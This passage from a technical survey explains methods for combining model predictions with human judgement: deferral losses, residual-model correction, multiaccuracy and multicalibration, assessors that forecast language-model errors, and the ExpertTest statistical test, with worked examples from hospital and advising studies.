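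Mozannar and colleagues use an integer program to minimise the number of training mistakes directly, which is possible for moderately sized datasets. For each past case i, let r_i be 1 if the rule defers and t_i be 1 if the model is wrong. The deferral loss counts the model's mistakes only where the rule keeps the model's answer, which gives the product (1 − r_i)t_i. This product is awkward for a solver, but because r_i and t_i are each 0 or 1, it equals max(0, t_i − r_i), which linear constraints can express. Further constraints set r_i and t_i according to which side of each boundary the case lies on.

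Commercial solvers can handle the resulting program, though it has two yes-or-no variables for every training case and takes longer to solve as the dataset grows. Testing a fixed model requires only one per case because researchers already know every t_i, which also removes the problem with the product. Users can also cap deferrals by adding one more linear constraint.

To compare methods, the researchers generated artificial data from two random halfspaces, one for the ideal model and one for the ideal deferral rule. On the side where the model should answer, 90% of labels followed the ideal model and the rest were coin tosses. The ideal model was therefore wrong 5% of the time there, while the person was wrong 40% of the time. On the side where the person should answer, every label was a coin toss, so no model could beat chance, but the person was wrong only 10% of the time. With 1,000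 training cases, the errors on new cases were as follows:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 7.5% |
| Integer program | 11.2% |
| RealizableSurrogate | 17.8% |
| Best earlier method (cross-entropy surrogate) | 21.4% |

The integer program minimises training mistakes directly, so its error is probably above the best possible mostly because it had only 1,000 cases to learn from. The surrogates have higher error because of how they train. If the two sides are equally large, no model alone could have an error below 27.5%, the average of 5% and 50%. Deferral could then gain 20 points over the best model. The integer program gains about 16 points, RealizableSurrogate about 10 and the cross-entropy surrogate about 6. Any of the three would detect an advantage this large, but a method that loses two thirds of the possible gain could easily miss a small one. All three trained the model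 and the deferral rule together, so a test of a fixed model may miss less of the possible gain.

The guarantees were a good guide to performance on noise-free data. RealizableSurrogate was 97.9% accurate, compared with 89.1% for the cross-entropy surrogate and 91.8% for one-versus-all. An older loss from Madras and colleagues, which is realizable-consistent but not consistent, did best at 99.2%. On noisy data, that loss was 77.4% accurate, compared with 87.9% for RealizableSurrogate.

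### Later guarantees, and how training can still go wrong

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether RealizableSurrogate was also consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, provided that the cost of deferring is simply whether the person is wrong. To allow for other costs, such as a fee for asking, they constructed a related loss with both guarantees. If deferring on a case costs c, this loss is

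1 − q(Y) − (1 − c) · q(defer)

which is the average cost of a system that picks an answer, or defers, at random in proportion to its shares. It is a natural smooth version of the deferral loss. But it is nearly flat when the system is confidently wrong, so small steps may make little progress from a bad starting point.

In 2025, Mao and colleagues extended both guarantees to systems with several experts. When the model is fixed and there are more than two options in all, their proof of realizable consistency assumes that at most one option is right on any given case. Competent doctors will often agree on the correct answer, which violates that assumption.

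Both guarantees describe the minimum of the loss and don't ensure that training will reach it. Montreuil and colleagues show how a consistent loss can train badly when there are several experts. In the cross-entropy surrogate, a case influences the scores more when more experts were right about it. If six out of eight were right, the case has seven times its usual influence. Training then concentrates on easy cases where most experts agree and neglects those where the choice between model and person matters most. One proposed remedy rewards only the correct expert with the highest score. But this lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, and a specialist in a rare condition may never score high enough to be useful.

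A model trained with their own loss estimates the probability of each answer separately from each expert's chance of being right, then compares the estimates. In tests on artificial data and three standard datasets, this was the only method they compared that stayed stable as the number of experts grew. With one person and a fixed model, it comes close to the method Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019.

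### When few of the person's answers are on record

All these methods need past cases that record both the outcome and the person's answer. A hospital may have thousands of outcomes but only a few dozen answers from any one doctor. Charusaie and colleagues point out that training in stages makes better use of such records, because the model can learn from every case with a known outcome and only the deferral rule needs the doctor's answers. They also propose choosing which cases to show the doctor, to learn quickly where the doctor makes mistakes. A test of an existing model can use all the doctor's answers to train the rule and measure its gain.

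A related shortage arises when a doctor can order a laboratory result but past records contain it for only some patients. The usual correction gives extra weight to the records that have the result. If half the records have it, each of those counts double and the rest count as zero. The estimated error then fluctuates with the number of results in the sample, even if the doctor's true error rate with the result is constant. Montreuil and colleagues reduce this noise by using the doctor's unaided answers, which they assume every record contains. They estimate how often the doctor is wrong with the result, separately for cases the doctor gets right and wrong without it. They then average the two rates, weighted by how often the doctor is right and wrong without the result, which every record helps to estimate. Suppose the two rates are 10% and 60%, and the doctor is wrong without the result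 20% of the time. The error rate with the result is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, the same as without it, so the result doesn't reduce errors overall.

When only a few of a person's answers are known, a model can try to fill in the rest. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a network to summarise an expert's few known answers and predict whether that expert would label a new image correctly. If so, the system uses the true label as the expert's answer. Otherwise, it uses a random wrong label. A deferral system then trains on these generated answers. In the hardest setting, each expert supplied only 20 real answers, two for each of ten kinds of image. As the number of real answers increased, the system's accuracy quickly approached that of a system with a full set of real answers.

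The experts were simulated, which made the task unusually easy. Each was always right about eight kinds of image and always wrong about the other two, so one answer could show whether an expert knew a given kind. A real doctor might be right 80% of the time about one condition and 70% about another, and two answers on each would rarely show the difference. Generated answers also contain no information about the person beyond what the network inferred from the real ones. They may help train a deferral rule, but researchers still have to measure the rule's gain on held-out cases that the person actually answered.

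## Residual models: predicting the model's error from what a person can see

A hospital with few recorded answers from a doctor can still find out whether the information available to the doctor predicts a model's errors. It can fit a residual model, which needs only the outcomes, the model's answers and a record of what the doctor could see.

### The procedure

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and nurses suspect it mispredicts for people who live alone. To test this, researchers run the frozen model on patients who were not in its training data and record the residuals. They use some of these patients to fit a second model that predicts the residual from V. On the rest, they compare the mean squared error with and without the predicted correction.

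In the example below, V records only whether the patient lives alone, so the second model predicts the average residual in each group. All numbers are in days.

| Patient lives | Residuals used for fitting | Correction | Residuals on fresh cases | Fresh cases after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3, 1, 2, 2 | +2 | 3, 1, 2, −1 | 1, −1, 0, −3 |
| With others | −1, 0, −2, 1 | −0.5 | −1, 1, −2, 0 | −0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 0.5 |

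On the fresh cases, the mean squared error falls from 2.625 to 2.0, a gain of 0.625. On the cases used for fitting, it falls from 3.0 to 0.875, an apparent gain more than three times as large. The gain looks larger there because the averages partly reflect chance in the eight patients used for fitting.

Eight fresh cases are far too few for a real test. Without the first patient in the table, the correction would have increased the total squared error. When records are scarce, researchers can fit the second model on nine tenths of the cases, measure the gain on the remaining tenth, and repeat this with a different tenth until every case has been tested once.

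### The economists' version

Economists were looking for predictable error in this way long before machine learning took it up. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, asked whether a forecast could be improved with no information except the forecast itself. They fitted a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = a + b × forecast + remaining error

Subtracting the forecast from both sides turns this into a residual model in which V is only the forecast:

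residual = a + (b − 1) × forecast + remaining error

If a is 0 and b is 1, no correction of this form helps. If b is 1 but a is not 0, every forecast is off by the same amount on average. If b is below 1, the forecasts vary too much, so even without any constant bias, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. If b is above 1, they vary too little.

One group of business forecasters in the study predicted America's gross national product for each year from 1953 to 1963. The line fitted to their forecasts had an intercept (a) of about 33 billion dollars and a slope (b) of 0.95. A forecast of 400 billion should therefore have been about 413 billion, and a forecast of 500 billion about 508 billion. The intercept alone is misleading, since none of these forecasts needed to go up by 33 billion. The usual test therefore checks whether a = 0 and b = 1 hold together.

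Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into three parts:

(average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of the forecasts + variance of the remaining error

A linear correction can remove the first two parts. For these forecasters, constant bias accounted for 39% of the squared error and the slope for 5%, leaving 55% that a linear correction could not remove. Across nine sets of forecasts, the removable share ranged from about 5%, for two forecasts of industrial production, to 88%, for one of consumer spending. The joint test rejected a = 0 and b = 1 in most cases. But each line was fitted to only ten or eleven years of data, and the shares were calculated from those same years, so they overstate how much the correction could have reduced a forecaster's later errors.

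*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the joint test to a large collection of quarterly survey forecasts made since 1968. Forecasters tended to underestimate inflation, and their inflation forecasts did very poorly on the test. Their forecasts of several other variables did much better.

Mincer and Zarnowitz note that a forecast can pass the test, by being unbiased and having a slope of 1, without being the best possible. A stricter standard, from the economist John Muth, requires a forecast to use all available information. To test for this, we add other facts to the regression, such as last month's unemployment rate, and check whether they help to predict the residual. This is a residual model with a larger V.

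### Multiaccuracy

A regression with a handful of coefficients looks for a handful of patterns. Computer scientists working on fairness wanted to check a model for bias in a huge number of overlapping groups at once, including groups that nobody had thought to name. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, start from a class of functions c, each with values between −1 and 1. The class might contain, for example, an indicator for every group that a combination of four features can define. Written in terms of the residual, a model is multiaccurate if

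E[c(V) · (Y − f(X))] ≤ α

for every c in the class, where α is a small tolerance. If the class also contains the negative of each function, the limit applies to errors in both directions.

When c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the left side is the group's average residual multiplied by its share of the population. If forecasts are 20 percentage points too low for a tenth of patients, the product is 0.02. The condition therefore allows larger errors in smaller groups. With α = 0.01, the model would still pass if its forecasts were off by 20 points for one patient in twenty.

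Multiaccuracy becomes efficiency when the class contains every function of V and α is zero. The average residual among cases that look alike, m(V), is a function of V, and its average product with the residual is E[m(V)²], which is positive unless m(V) is zero everywhere. But a limited sample can't rule out every function, so in practice the tester has to choose a class, and a pass means only that no pattern in that class predicts the errors.

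A failed check converts directly into a gain. Write R for the residual. Adding η · c(V) to the model's answer reduces the mean squared error by 2η E[cR] − η² E[c²]. The best choice is η = E[cR] / E[c²], and the reduction is then

(E[cR])² / E[c²]

For the tenth of patients whose forecasts are 20 points too low, this is 0.02² / 0.1 = 0.004, and the best η is 0.2, which equals the size of the bias.

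### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of an error that multiaccuracy misses. Everyone in a group has a true probability of one half, but a model forecasts 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, with nothing to distinguish the two halves. The average forecast is right, so someone who knows only who is in the group finds no bias. Anyone who also sees the forecasts can tell that the 1s are too high and the 0s too low, and replacing them all with one half would cut the mean squared error from 0.5 to 0.25.

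Ordinary calibration has the opposite weakness, because it can miss errors within groups. In the bleeding example, the forecasts were calibrated, yet someone who knew which patients took blood thinners could correct them. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, addresses both weaknesses by requiring the average residual to be close to zero among members of each group who received the same forecast.

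The relevant condition depends on whether the person sees the model's answer. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical board that receives patient files containing either real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the model's probabilities. The model passes if the board can't tell which it has. A board that never sees the forecasts can enforce only multiaccuracy, while one that sees them can enforce multicalibration. Efficiency, as defined here, assumes the person sees the model's answer, so it corresponds to multicalibration.

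Dwork and colleagues also consider boards that can run the model on other patients or read its code. They prove, under plausible assumptions about the limits of computation, that a model may have to be far more complex to withstand such a board. People who use a model every day often have some of this access. For example, a doctor can re-enter a patient's data with a slightly different pulse and see the score jump, which records of past forecasts might not reveal.

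### Correcting a model in rounds

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a procedure for reaching multiaccuracy. It starts by forecasting a probability of one half for everyone. It then searches for a group whose average forecast is off by more than the tolerance, and shifts every forecast in that group by the average error. Because groups overlap, correcting one can make the forecasts for another less accurate, so the search starts again after each correction.

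The process ends because every shift brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities. If every group contains at least a tenth of the population and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, each shift lowers the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. That distance starts at 0.25 or less, so there can be at most 1,000 shifts, assuming the group averages are known exactly. A similar procedure achieves multicalibration by also dividing each group according to the forecasts.

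They also prove that if making an existing model multicalibrated changes its forecasts substantially, the new forecasts are more accurate. The difficult part is finding a biased group, which in general is as hard as agnostic learning (finding a rule that fits noisy labels better than chance). For many kinds of group, no efficient method is known.

Kim and colleagues replace the search through groups with an ordinary learning algorithm, which they call the auditor. In each round, the auditor fits the current residual on fresh cases three times: on all of them, on those the original model put above one half, and on those it put below. The procedure keeps the fit most strongly correlated with the residual and uses it to scale the forecasts up or down. It stops when the strongest correlation is within the tolerance. The procedure resembles boosting, which builds an accurate model from many crude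 ones, but it starts from a finished model and corrects only the errors the auditor can find.

They tested it on four datasets. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on held-out cases, overall and for a group the original model performed poorly on.

| Task | All, before | All, after | Group | Group, before | Group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from photographs (LFW+a) | 5.4 | 4.1 | Women | 23.1 | 11.3 |
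| Sex from photographs (PPB) | 9.9 | 3.9 | Dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 |
| Income above $50,000 | 19.3 | 14.7 | Men | 24.2 | 18.3 |
| Simulated disease | 18.9 | 16.0 | Older women | 36.8 | 26.5 |

The 4.1% for LFW+a is probably a misprint, because the paper's separate figures for women and men imply 4.9%. Even so, all four models had errors that a fairly simple second model could predict. For PPB, the auditor had only 855 photographs to learn from.

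The photograph results partly reflect a change of setting. The original model was trained on a separate collection of celebrity photographs. LFW+a contains a similar mix of people, but PPB has a more even balance of sex and skin colour. A change of setting is a less likely explanation for the income result, because the auditor used the same features as the original model and people from the same dataset. Over 50 rounds, a decision tree fitted to the residuals of about 3,000 people removed almost a quarter of the errors of a neural network trained on 27,000, so the network had not made full use of its inputs.

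After the correction, the error rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2% in LFW+a and from 0.4% to 1.8% in PPB. Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" guarantee, but it allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a further margin. An average gain is enough to show that error was exploitable, but someone who wants to use the correction would need to check whose error rates it raises.

The auditor's corrections can also help people see patterns in the model's errors. Kim and colleagues sorted the PPB photographs by the size of the correction. In the first round, the three largest corrections were for women, while the photographs with almost no correction showed men in suits. In the second round, the largest were all for dark-skinned women. A person could describe the pattern in a sentence from these photographs, but not from the auditor's coefficients.

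### What goes into V

When V contains the same information as X, a residual model tests whether the original model has used its inputs well. The income experiment is such a test. Its gain requires no human knowledge, and a better-trained model could also achieve it.

Giving the residual model a fact that the original model never received, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, tests for missing information. But a residual model fitted on that fact alone can mislead. Older patients are more likely to take blood thinners, so if the score underestimates the risk from old age, residuals will be higher among patients on blood thinners even if the drugs make no difference. Comparing a residual model fitted on X with one fitted on X plus the new fact, using fresh cases, avoids this problem. Only the second model's extra gain shows that the new fact adds useful information.

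Features coded by people come closest to showing what a particular person could exploit. If nurses record whether each patient looks frail, and that record predicts the residual, the nurses have noticed something useful. However, coding loses information. A nurse may distinguish a patient who is slightly unsteady from one who can't stand, but the form allows only yes or no.

Researchers can avoid coding what the person saw by giving the second model the material itself, such as a photograph or a page of notes. For this reason, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extend their method for combining human and algorithmic predictions to free-text clinical notes. A model given raw material can detect more error than the person would have noticed, since it may use patterns in a photograph that are too faint for people to see. If it succeeds, that shows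 the person had enough evidence in front of them to predict the error, but not whether they could have used it unaided.

The way images are represented can affect how well an auditor corrects a model's errors. Kim and colleagues gave their auditor three representations of the same photographs. One came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, and the others came from the last two layers of the model under test. On PPB, the error after correction was 3.9% with the autoencoder, and 4.3% and 5.1% with the model's layers. The autoencoder has to preserve details such as skin colour, whereas a network that classifies by sex can discard anything it doesn't use, including information that would help predict its errors. The evidence is limited to one dataset, because the advantage disappears on LFW+a if the error there was really 4.9%.

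Adding features to V never reduces the largest possible gain, E[m(V)²], because a second model need not use them. But each added feature makes the second model more likely to fit noise in the data. A test with 300 patients and 200 features may find nothing even though one of those features, tested alone, would have predicted the residual well.

### When the person's own answers are poor

Someone may notice the right things and still draw bad conclusions from them. Suppose a model predicts hospital stays and is always wrong by two days, too high half the time and too low the other half, so its mean squared error is 4. A nurse senses which way the model is wrong but overreacts. On average, her estimate is four times as far from the model's prediction as it should be, so it overshoots the true value by three times the model's error. Her estimates also have random scatter with a variance of 16,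 so her mean squared error is 3² × 4 + 16 = 52.

If this is true of every kind of patient, deferral can't help, because her answer is much worse than the model's. But a residual model can use the gap between her answer and the model's, D = H − f(X), as its only feature. The best linear correction multiplies D by Cov(R, D) / Var(D), which is 16 / 80 = 0.2. The mean squared error falls by Cov(R, D)² / Var(D) = 3.2, from 4 to 0.8.

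The corrected prediction is 80% of the model's answer plus 20% of the nurse's. Deferral allows only weights of zero and one, but a residual model can use any weight, as long as the gap between the two answers is correlated with the model's error. It can give the nurse's answer a negative weight if the truth tends to lie on the opposite side of the model's answer from hers.

A residual model can also work without the person's own answer. If she records what makes her suspicious, the model can learn from past cases how much each sign matters. This helps people who know what to look for but have not seen enough outcomes to judge how large the correction should be.

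### When nobody recorded the cue

A residual model cannot correct errors using information that had no effect on the records. In the earlier bleeding example, patients had a forecast risk of 30%, and a fifth of them took blood thinners. The true risk was 50% for that fifth and 25% for the others, so recording the drugs could have reduced mean squared error by 0.010. Suppose doctors asked about blood thinners but recorded only whether they admitted the patient. They admitted 80% of patients on blood thinners and 40% of the rest, and within each of those two groups the decision was unrelated to the patient's risk.

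A third of the admitted patients then take blood thinners, compared with one in thirteen of those sent home. The average risk is about 33% among all admitted patients and about 27% among those sent home. A residual model that uses the admission decision can therefore shift the forecasts by only about 3 points in either direction, and the largest possible gain is about 0.001. This is a tenth of the gain the doctors' question could have provided, and detecting it would take a very large number of cases.

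Other records can sometimes substitute for a missing cue. Kim and colleagues withheld race and sex from the auditor in the photograph and income experiments, and age and sex in the disease experiment. The auditor still found many of the errors, because other features were correlated with these categories. Similarly, a blood thinner on a patient's prescription list might reveal a heart condition. But the records may contain no substitute for something a doctor notices in a patient's manner.

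A second model can also miss a pattern that is fully recorded. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor misses mistakes that are too complicated for it. For example, if a drug raises the risk for young patients and lowers it by the same amount for old ones, a linear auditor finds nothing unless someone gives it the combination of drug and age as a feature.

### Answers that are only right or wrong

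Many models output a label or text instead of a number, and researchers usually score each answer as right or wrong. A second model can then learn to predict that score. Language model researchers call this second model an assessor if it predicts the score from the question alone.

An assessor that only predicts whether the model is wrong can still improve yes-or-no answers, by reversing those that are more likely wrong than right. When a question has k options and the model's choice is right with probability q, a random pick from the others is right with probability (1 − q)/(k − 1), which is higher than q only if q is below 1/k. With four options, the assessor would therefore have to find cases where the model is right less than 25% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. When the model writes free text, knowing that an answer is probably wrong does not provide a better one.

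An assessor can still correct the model's confidence. If a language model reports a 90% chance that its answer is right, that number is a forecast, and it has its own residual. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a small language model on the past successes and failures of eight models, including itself, to judge whether a given answer was correct. For Llama3-70B's answers, the average gap between confidence and actual success was 0.200 using Llama3-70B's own confidence and 0.025 using the small model's. Llama3-70B's confidence was therefore highly exploitable, although the small model did not offer better answers.

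### Forecasting a language model's failures from the prompt

The usual measure for assessors is the AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this task, *PredictaBoard*. They used the records of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a collection of over 11,000 exam questions. For each model, they trained twelve assessors by combining four ways of turning the question's text into numbers with three standard classifiers. Most of the 492 model-assessor pairs performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

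They also measured what share of questions a system could accept while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. The best pairs did well at a limit of 20%, which is undemanding for a model that is already right 75% of the time. The share they could accept fell drastically at limits of 10% and 5%, and it was lower still on BIG-Bench-Hard, a benchmark whose questions the assessors had not learned from. The scoring rewards only rejecting questions, so it doesn't test whether an assessor can lead to a better answer.

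Features that people can understand have done better. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences, and added a nineteenth feature for how hard the answer is to guess. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. They then tried to predict from these features which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

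| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Averaged word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The assessor using the 19 features matched the one using the full text on familiar tasks and beat it on new ones, where patterns in wording are less likely to carry over. On entirely new benchmarks, the feature-based assessor's AUROC fell to 0.75, and the other two assessors' scores fell further. Six well-chosen features worked almost as well as all 19. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the same rubrics to train assessors.

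These scores are much higher than PredictaBoard's but aren't directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues mixed very easy tasks with very hard ones, and an assessor can earn a high AUROC just by telling them apart. Even their crude word averages reached 0.81, well above what more modern text representations achieved within any single benchmark in PredictaBoard. A person trying to predict which of twenty similar questions a model will get wrong has a task more like PredictaBoard's.

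People seem to be poor at predicting a model's errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which participants only marginally beat random guessing at predicting GPT-4's performance. An assessor that succeeds using features people can read therefore shows what people could learn to notice, not what they already know.

The prompt may also become less informative about a model's errors as models improve. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems with different amounts of reasoning. Its success rate rose from 87% at the low setting to 92% at the high setting. Over the same range, the AUROC of an assessor that used only the words in the problem fell from 0.68 to 0.58, and that of an assessor that used the problem's length fell from 0.62 to 0.46, slightly worse than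 chance. A linear probe, which uses the model's internal activity before the model starts to answer, fell from 0.78 to 0.64, though a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting. Some of the failures were still predictable, but mainly from information that users can't see.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared how hard about 4,000 competition problems were for the model and for secondary-school students. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the difficulty the probe predicted for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. A teacher's sense of which problems are hard therefore becomes a less reliable guide to where such a model will fail.

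Errors are easier to predict from the question and answer together than from the question alone. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, no better than always predicting success, since it answers about 78% of these questions correctly. Training Qwen2.5-72B to predict Llama's success gave almost the same result, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own errors. When both models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen judged them better than Llama did, probably because Qwen has more of the relevant knowledge. An assessor like that may predict a failure because it can produce the right answer itself.

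Without such knowledge, a better answer has to come from somewhere else. Lugoloobi and colleagues deferred to other models instead of a person, using their probes to send each problem to one of several language models. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model while reducing the cost by up to 70%, and in some configurations it was more accurate than any single model. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) predicts failures on prompts that contain corrupted text, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80 across five models. Flagging the riskiest tenth of prompts catches between 16% and 33% of the failures. The paper proposes responding to a flag by asking for a cleaner prompt, running the prompt again or checking the answer more thoroughly.

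Efficiency concerns the direction of errors, which a right-or-wrong score discards. If a language model estimates that a patient will stay in hospital for five days, a stay of eight days and a stay of two are both scored as failures. To test whether people can exploit a language model's errors, researchers could ask it for numbers or probabilities, keep the signed residuals, and use Zhou and colleagues' readable features as V.

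## Testing whether an expert's judgement adds to the model

A doctor's decision can reflect information that isn't in the patient's record. If, among patients with identical records, doctors tend to admit those who go on to do badly, the doctors are probably responding to something they saw or heard. Alur and colleagues built a statistical test, ExpertTest, on this idea. It uses only the model's inputs, the expert's answers and the outcomes. It doesn't fit a deferral rule or a residual model, so it has no training that could go wrong and needs no held-out cases.

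### Swapping answers between matching cases

Suppose doctors admitted one of two patients with the same inputs and sent the other home, and only the admitted patient had an adverse outcome. Both decisions were right, and swapping them in the records would make both wrong. If the doctors had used only the inputs, with some random variation, the actual and swapped decisions would have been equally likely, so a single pair proves nothing. But if swapping consistently makes the decisions worse across many pairs, the doctors could tell apart patients whom no algorithm could distinguish using those inputs.

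To run the test, researchers choose L pairs of cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so. They toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two answers, and repeat this K times to create K artificial datasets. The p-value is roughly the share of artificial datasets in which the expert has a lower loss than in the real one, with ties decided at random. The null hypothesis is

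Y ⊥ H | X

which means that among cases with the same inputs, the expert's answer is unrelated to the outcome.

If the loss is squared error, swapping the expert's answers h₁ and h₂ between cases with outcomes y₁ and y₂ changes the total loss by 2(y₁ − y₂)(h₁ − h₂). The change is positive when the case with the higher answer also had the higher outcome, so the test detects experts whose answers rise and fall with the outcome. An expert who reliably gave the higher answer to the case with the lower outcome would also have useful information, but swapping those answers would reduce the loss. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the answers reversed to detect such an expert.

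Alur and colleagues tried the test on a noisier version of the example in which Y = X + U and the person reports only the signs of X and U. The model's mean squared error was 1.33, while the person's was 2.67, or 1.92 after the best linear rescaling. With 100 pairs drawn from 1,000 cases, the test still detected the person's knowledge of U in 94 of 100 simulated datasets. When the researchers matched cases on U as well as X, so that the person had nothing to add, the test gave a false alarm in 3% of datasets.

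### The bleeding patients

The doctors who treated the 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding were much less accurate than the best threshold on the Glasgow-Blatchford score. But when Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values of the score's nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because a swap matters only if the doctors admitted exactly one of the two patients and exactly one had an adverse outcome. The doctors admitted 86% of all patients, so in most pairs they admitted both patients.

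If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, they would have been equally likely to admit the right or the wrong patient in each of the 44 informative pairs, and the chance of two or fewer wrong admissions would have been below one in ten billion. The published p-value is only "<.001" because 1,000 artificial datasets can't yield a value below 1/1,001. The result also doesn't depend on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous bleed than to admit a patient unnecessarily. Each swap that matters adds or removes one mistake of each kind, so weighting them differently can't change whether the swap makes the decisions better or worse.

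The gain can be small even when the evidence is this strong. Over the 1,000 pairs, the average of (y₁ − y₂)(h₁ − h₂) is (42 − 2)/1,000 = 0.04. This estimates twice the covariance between decision and outcome among patients with the same inputs, so the covariance is about 0.02. The variance of the decisions is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.12. Adding the decisions to the best possible model of the nine inputs would therefore reduce its mean squared error by at least 0.02²/0.12, or roughly 0.003. The reduction could be larger if the doctors' knowledge mostly concerns certain kinds of patient.

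### False positives from inexact pairs

The test is exact only if paired cases have identical inputs. Suppose it pairs a 70-year-old with a 60-year-old. A doctor who goes by age alone admits older patients more often, and older patients do badly more often, so swapping the doctor's two decisions tends to add mistakes even though the doctor uses only information in X.

A fair coin is the wrong coin for such a pair. Say doctors admit 60% of patients like the first and 50% of patients like the second. If they admitted exactly one of the two, the odds that it was the first are 0.6 × 0.5 to 0.4 × 0.5, or 3 to 2. The coin should come up one way 60% of the time, so a fair one is off by 0.1. Alur and colleagues prove that if ε is the largest such discrepancy among the L pairs, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive with probability at most

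0.05 + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1)

With ε = 0.001, 100 pairs can raise the false-positive rate by as much as 10 percentage points, and 1,000 pairs by as much as 63. These are worst-case figures, but the actual increase can also be large. In a simulation where the expert used only the three recorded inputs, pairing up all 500 cases produced a false positive every time.

More data brings the closest pairs closer together, but slowly when there are many inputs. The large-sample guarantee requires the number of pairs to grow more slowly than the d-th root of the number of cases, where d is the number of inputs. The ninth root of 3,617 is about 2.5, so the guarantee is of little practical use for nine finely measured inputs, and the bleeding study depends on having identical pairs.

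Those pairs are identical partly because the score rounds its inputs, for example by converting haemoglobin to a six-point scale. A doctor who reads the exact level could distinguish patients whose rounded values are the same, and so could a better algorithm. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the exact measurements, and again with pairs matched only on the final score.

| How the 1,000 pairs were matched | Swap adds mistakes | Swap removes mistakes |
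|---|---|---|
| Nine inputs, rounded as in the score | 42 | 2 |
| Nine inputs, exact measurements | 36 | 6 |
| Final score | 36 | 3 |

No two patients had exactly the same measurements, but the 1,000 closest pairs were very close. A split of 36 to 6 is still far from chance, so rounding is unlikely to explain most of what the doctors knew.

### When the expert's decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest also assumes that the expert's answer has no effect on the outcome. But a doctor's decision to admit a patient, which the test treats as a prediction, can also affect the patient's treatment. In the bleeding study, an adverse outcome meant an urgent procedure in hospital to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. If two patients were bleeding equally badly and a doctor admitted one of them at random, the admitted patient might have the procedure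 and count as an adverse outcome, while the other might stop bleeding at home and not count as one. The doctor would then appear to have predicted the outcomes, even though the choice was random.

Two facts reduce this risk. A specialist usually decided on the procedure, not the emergency doctor who had admitted the patient, and the researchers could see when a discharged patient came back with bleeding, unless the patient went to a different hospital group. The 42-to-2 split is so lopsided that these unseen patients probably don't explain all of it, but the data can't rule out that they explain some of it.

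The problem is unavoidable with college advisers, because their job is to change outcomes. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to an advising programme at Georgia State University that combined automated alerts with regular meetings. A randomised trial had already found that the programme improved grades and graduation rates. The researchers wanted to know whether advisers were using knowledge that an algorithm lacked. Advisers had logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting, such as correcting a schedule or recommending career counselling. For each kind, the researchers paired similar students and tested whether receiving that help predicted high grades or returning the next term. They ran every test in both directions, since good advisers may direct help to students who are likely to struggle.

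Five of the 20 kinds of help were significantly associated with a student outcome after correction for multiple testing, and these five made up 67% of everything the advisers did. Developing a degree plan was associated with higher grades. Correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress and telling a student to make an appointment were each associated with lower grades. Recommending a schedule was associated with students returning the next term.

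Schechtman and colleagues prove that such a result shows only that the help changes outcomes for some students, that advisers act on information outside X, or both. No analysis of the recorded inputs, actions and outcomes alone can establish that advisers aimed the right help at the right students, because a different causal process can produce exactly the same data. For example, the students who ask about next term's schedule may be those who already plan to return.

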